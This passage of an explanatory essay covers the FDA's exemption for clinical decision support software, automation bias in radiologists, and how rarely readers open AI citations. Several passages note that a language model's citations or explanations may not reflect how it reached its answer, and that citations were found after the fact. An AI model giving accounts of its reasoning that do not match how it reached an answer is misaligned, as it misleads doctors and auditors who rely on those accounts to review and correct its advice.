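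| Memorial truck | Yes, in ordinary talk | Text and purpose conflict | A truck on a pedestal endangers nobody, but the system has no authority to make exceptions | Apply to the park authority |

The trace should also record the definition used, even if it is only "ordinary meaning, no statutory definition", and the evidence for it. A bare citation of the park rule would look the same in all four rows. Recording the position and the reason lets the visitor see that the advice about her bicycle depends on a judgement about safety, and dispute that judgement. If the authority later explains that its concern was engine noise, the system's operator can find the advice that relied on safety and revise it to allow the bicycle while still excluding the car.

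## US medical software law and whether people check the basis of advice

A trace that explains a ruling on bicycles helps the park visitor dispute the ruling only if she reads the trace. Under US law, software that advises doctors can avoid regulation as a medical device if, among other conditions, its developer intends doctors to be able to review the basis of the advice themselves. But experiments suggest that most people who receive a citation don't open it, and that even experienced doctors often accept wrong advice.

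### The four criteria

Congress created the exemption in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, which added section 520(o)(1)(E) to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States. Its current reading of the section is in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance dated 29 January 2026 that binds neither the agency nor developers. To be exempt, software must meet all four criteria:

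| Criterion | Example that meets it | Example that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals or patterns | Software that uses one laboratory result for blood glucose | Software that uses readings from a continuous glucose monitor |
| 2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's record or a guideline | Software that uses a radiologist's written report | Software that analyses the scan itself |
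| 3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health care professional | A ranked list of treatments for an irregular heartbeat | An insulin calculator for patients |
| 4. It enables the professional to review the basis independently, so that the developer does not intend them to rely primarily on the recommendation | Treatment options shown with the guideline and the patient's matching details | A sepsis alarm |

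A warning that a prescription conflicts with a recorded allergy, like the penicillin warning in the first section, can be exempt, but a sepsis alarm can't because it gives a specific diagnosis and leaves the doctor too little time to review the basis for it.

For the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling provide:

- its purpose, and the users and patients it is for
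- the information it needs about a patient, and how to obtain it
- a plain-language account of the method, the data behind it and the results of validation studies
- the relevant facts about this patient, including any missing or unexpected values

The doctor should also be able to identify the sources, such as a guideline with its date or version, and understand how the patient's data matched the guideline's conditions. That information is close to a full trace, which covers the rule of practice as well as the concept.

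The statute concerns what the developer intends, so on its wording, a doctor who never opens the guideline doesn't turn exempt software into a device. The FDA does note that some developers may need to test whether users can review the basis of the advice. Because exempt software avoids the FDA's oversight of devices, the doctor's review has to catch errors that a regulator might otherwise have found.

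### Changes since the 2022 guidance

Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that critics of the 2022 version, including the chairman of the Senate's health committee, accused the FDA of adding conditions that the statute doesn't contain. The agency made three relevant changes in January 2026:

- **Single recommendations.** Software that gives one specific answer instead of options still fails the third criterion. But the FDA no longer intends to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. One example is software that recommends a particular antibiotic from a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. The 2022 version had eliminated enforcement discretion, according to the National Law Review.
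- **Urgent decisions.** In 2022 the FDA considered urgency under the third criterion, and it now does so under the fourth.
- **Medical information.** The 2022 version defined information about a patient as the kind that clinicians typically discuss, as the National Law Review explains. Less commonly discussed information can now qualify if accepted sources support its relevance.

Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) calls the updates incremental. That seems fair for the fourth criterion, since doctors must still be able to review the basis of the advice. The change to single recommendations could matter more, because the developer must initially decide whether a patient has only one appropriate option.

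### A cancer adviser and a depression adviser

Two of the FDA's examples are nearly identical, but the agency classifies them differently. Both programs take a patient's diagnosis and details such as age from the record, search a database of clinical studies, and rank approved treatments by the outcomes in those studies.

| | Cancer drugs | Depression treatments |
|---|---|---|
| Does the doctor know which patient details the software used? | Yes | Yes |
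| Is there time to review the studies? | Yes | Yes |
| Are the full study reports available? | Yes | No |
| Does the software identify the studies closest to this patient? | Yes | No |
| Does it show warnings from the drug labelling? | Yes | No |
| Result | Exempt | Device |

Suppose the depression program ranks a drug first for a 78-year-old because it worked well in studies of much younger adults. From the ranking alone, the doctor could not notice the mismatch. If she also had the study reports and the closest matches, she could see that none of the patients were over 60.

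The two programs could use the same ranking method and be equally accurate. The developer of the depression program could make it exempt by adding the missing information, without changing any recommendations. The fourth criterion therefore gives developers a reason to disclose information, but this improves care only if doctors use the information.

Reading five study reports of 5,000 words each at 240 words a minute would take a doctor about an hour and three-quarters. To avoid overload, the FDA recommends showing the information most relevant to the decision first, but a summary may not show the doctor the whole basis for the advice.

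### Whether the software shows its real basis

Independent review can work only if the software shows the actual basis for its advice, and the doctor has the competence and time to judge that basis and does so.

AI search tools for the public don't always meet even the first condition. *Synthetic Sources* (2026) tested four of them with 712 questions and found no citations in 8.8% of the 2,848 answers, and in 11.6% of the answers to health questions. Readers can see when a citation is missing, but a partial basis is harder to recognise. In another example from the FDA, a program suggests follow-up after a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. Its developer discloses that the training data covered 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites, but not which facts from the patient's record the program uses or which of them most influenced the suggestion. The FDA therefore classes it as a device.

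The second condition is harder to check from outside because, as with the legal research tools, a language model's citations may not reflect how it reached its answer. The FDA recommends explaining how the software applied its logic to the patient, but its recommendations for the fourth criterion don't specifically include testing whether that explanation matches how the software reached its answer.

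### Radiologists who receive wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a suggestion from a machine. The review *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

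| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group misread more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. The researchers had deliberately built up trust first, so the figures don't predict error rates in a hospital.

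*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent trial of whether explanations help. In it, 101 US radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases from short descriptions and scans, with no upper time limit. One group worked alone. The other three groups received advice from GPT-4, including its mistakes, each in a different format: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

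| | Brief answer | List of five | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases GPT-4 got wrong, out of 20 | 5 | 7 | 4 |
| Gain in accuracy over working alone | 5.0 points (not significant) | 2.5 points (not significant) | 12.2 points |
| Followed a wrong diagnosis with a wrong explanation | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |
| Followed a wrong diagnosis with a correct explanation | 25.0% | 63.3% | No such cases |
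| Followed a correct diagnosis with a correct explanation | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Followed a correct diagnosis with a wrong explanation | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |

(For the list, the figures refer to the first diagnosis. The first row is calculated from the model's published accuracy.)

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors identify and correct the model's errors. It helped more than the list did, but radiologists who received a brief answer rejected wrong diagnoses about as often as those who received the reasoning, so it gave no visible advantage over almost no explanation. The step-by-step group also accepted 94.0% of the correct diagnoses that came with a wrong explanation, which suggests that errors in the reasoning seldom led them to reject a correct diagnosis.

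Part of the 12.2-point gain may have come from better advice, because GPT-4 made the fewest mistakes when it reasoned step by step. The gain remained when the researchers adjusted for whether the advice was correct. It was no longer significant when they compared only cases in which the advice was right in all three formats or wrong in all three, but this excluded the cases where the format could matter most.

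The rates for wrong advice come from only four to seven cases per format, and the cases were not all the same. "Followed" means only that the radiologist gave the same diagnosis as the model, so the rates include radiologists who would have made the same mistake without the advice.

Under the third criterion, the FDA regards a list of options as support for a doctor's judgement and a single specific answer as closer to a directive, yet in this trial the list misled doctors most. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named diagnoses discourage doctors from thinking of a sixth. The trial doesn't test the exemption directly, since software that analyses scans is a device anyway. It also used GPT-4, which is now an old model.

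Independent judgement can also introduce errors. GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any of the groups of radiologists, so they sometimes replaced a correct diagnosis with a wrong one. As software improves, doctors who override it will be wrong more often, unless they can tell which advice to doubt.

### How often readers open citations

These radiologists had the explanation in front of them, but a citation requires the reader to do something. Three studies measured how often people do:

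| Study | Readers | Action | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* | 197 paid participants who received citations | Moved the mouse over a citation to see its web address | 9.8% of answers |
| Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* | 12 students using nine chatbots | Clicked on a reference | At most about 12% |
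| *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) | A panel of Google users | Clicked on a source cited in an AI summary | 1% of visits |

Although the researchers had asked the students to evaluate the accuracy of the answers, the students rarely clicked on references. They hovered over them more often, up to about 22% of the time with ChatGPT, which suggests that a preview of the cited passage would reach more readers than a link.

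None of these readers was a doctor treating a patient. A doctor has more reason to check the basis of advice but may have less time to do so, and the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to software more when its output is harder to verify.

### Whether irrelevant citations raise trust

Ding and colleagues also tested how citations affect trust among people who mostly don't open them. In March 2024, 303 participants each asked ten questions of their choice and rated their trust in ChatGPT's answers from 1 to 10. The researchers randomly assigned them to see no citations, one or five. Of those who saw citations, some got relevant ones and the others got links that the software had picked at random from earlier participants' questions.

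Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five was not significant. The relevant citations raised trust even though the answers were not based on them. The software found them afterwards by searching Google for pages that matched what ChatGPT had written.

According to the paper's summary, random citations also raised trust, but the evidence for this is weak. In the main analysis, relevant citations added 0.39 points and making them random subtracted 0.27, leaving a gain of about 0.13 over no citations. A rough calculation from the published averages and group sizes gives a standard error of about 0.11, so the gain could easily be due to chance. When participants checked a random citation, their average trust was 7.55, not significantly different from the 7.73 for answers without citations.

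Participants who checked a citation tended to trust the answer less, but checking may not have lowered their trust, since people who already doubt an answer have more reason to check it. The measure of checking is also crude because it can count a mouse passing over a link by accident. Of the participants who saw five citations, 58% checked at least one, compared with 25% of those who saw one citation, but some of that difference may come from accidental passes, which are more likely with five links.

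*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) studied preferences instead of ratings. Visitors to a public website asked a question, received answers from two unnamed models with web search, and voted for the better answer. The researchers collected 12,652 votes between March and May 2025. For about 800 conversations, they used a language model to classify each cited page as supporting the claim beside it, contradicting it or being irrelevant.

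They then fitted a Bradley-Terry model, which estimates how a difference between two answers changes the odds that a user prefers one of them:

Odds of preferring A = e^(score of A's model − score of B's model + β × difference between the answers)

A one-unit advantage in supporting citations on the study's normalised scale multiplies the odds by 1.34 (β = 0.29), and the same advantage in irrelevant citations multiplies them by 1.31 (β = 0.27). Contradicting citations had no significant effect.

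Miroyan and colleagues conclude that users don't distinguish between supporting and irrelevant citations, but their data is correlational. Users also preferred longer answers (β = 0.33), which have room for more citations of every kind. Many of the "irrelevant" citations were loosely related to the claim, so they were harder to spot than Ding's random links. The two studies are consistent with readers who notice that citations are present and may glance at the web addresses, but seldom compare the page with the claim.

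### Traces as records for auditors, developers and courts

A trace can be useful even if the person who receives the advice ignores it. If a thousand people read a public answer and 1% open its citation, about ten will see whether the source supports it, and one complaint may be enough to get the answer corrected. Advice about a particular patient may have only one reader, so it lacks this protection, but an auditor can examine many patients' records together. If 1% of a hospital's recommendations misapply a guideline, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.99^300), though the auditor still has to recognise the mistake.

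Audits can also reveal patterns that no single reader would see. *Synthetic Sources* found that the four search tools drew disproportionately on a small set of websites. A developer can use traces to find every recommendation that relied on a withdrawn guideline.

The citations on the screen are not enough for an audit. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) warns against treating displayed citations as a complete record of retrieval, and points to research that distinguishes the pages a tool visited from those it cited. An auditor needs the patient data the model received, the passages in its prompt, the versions of the model and the guideline, the answer, and what the doctor then did. The FDA's device rules don't require developers of exempt software to keep any of this, so a hospital would have to ask for it in the contract.

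This is a good argument for keeping traces but a weaker defence of the exemption. The fourth criterion relies on a doctor's review before treatment. An audit usually happens afterwards, so it can prevent later errors but comes too late for the first patient given the wrong drug.

A court could use the same record to establish what the doctor knew. If it shows that the software displayed a contraindication that she never opened, the patient's lawyer could argue that she was careless. The developer could use the same entry to show that the basis for the advice was available, although the experiments on citations suggest that developers should expect many users not to check it.
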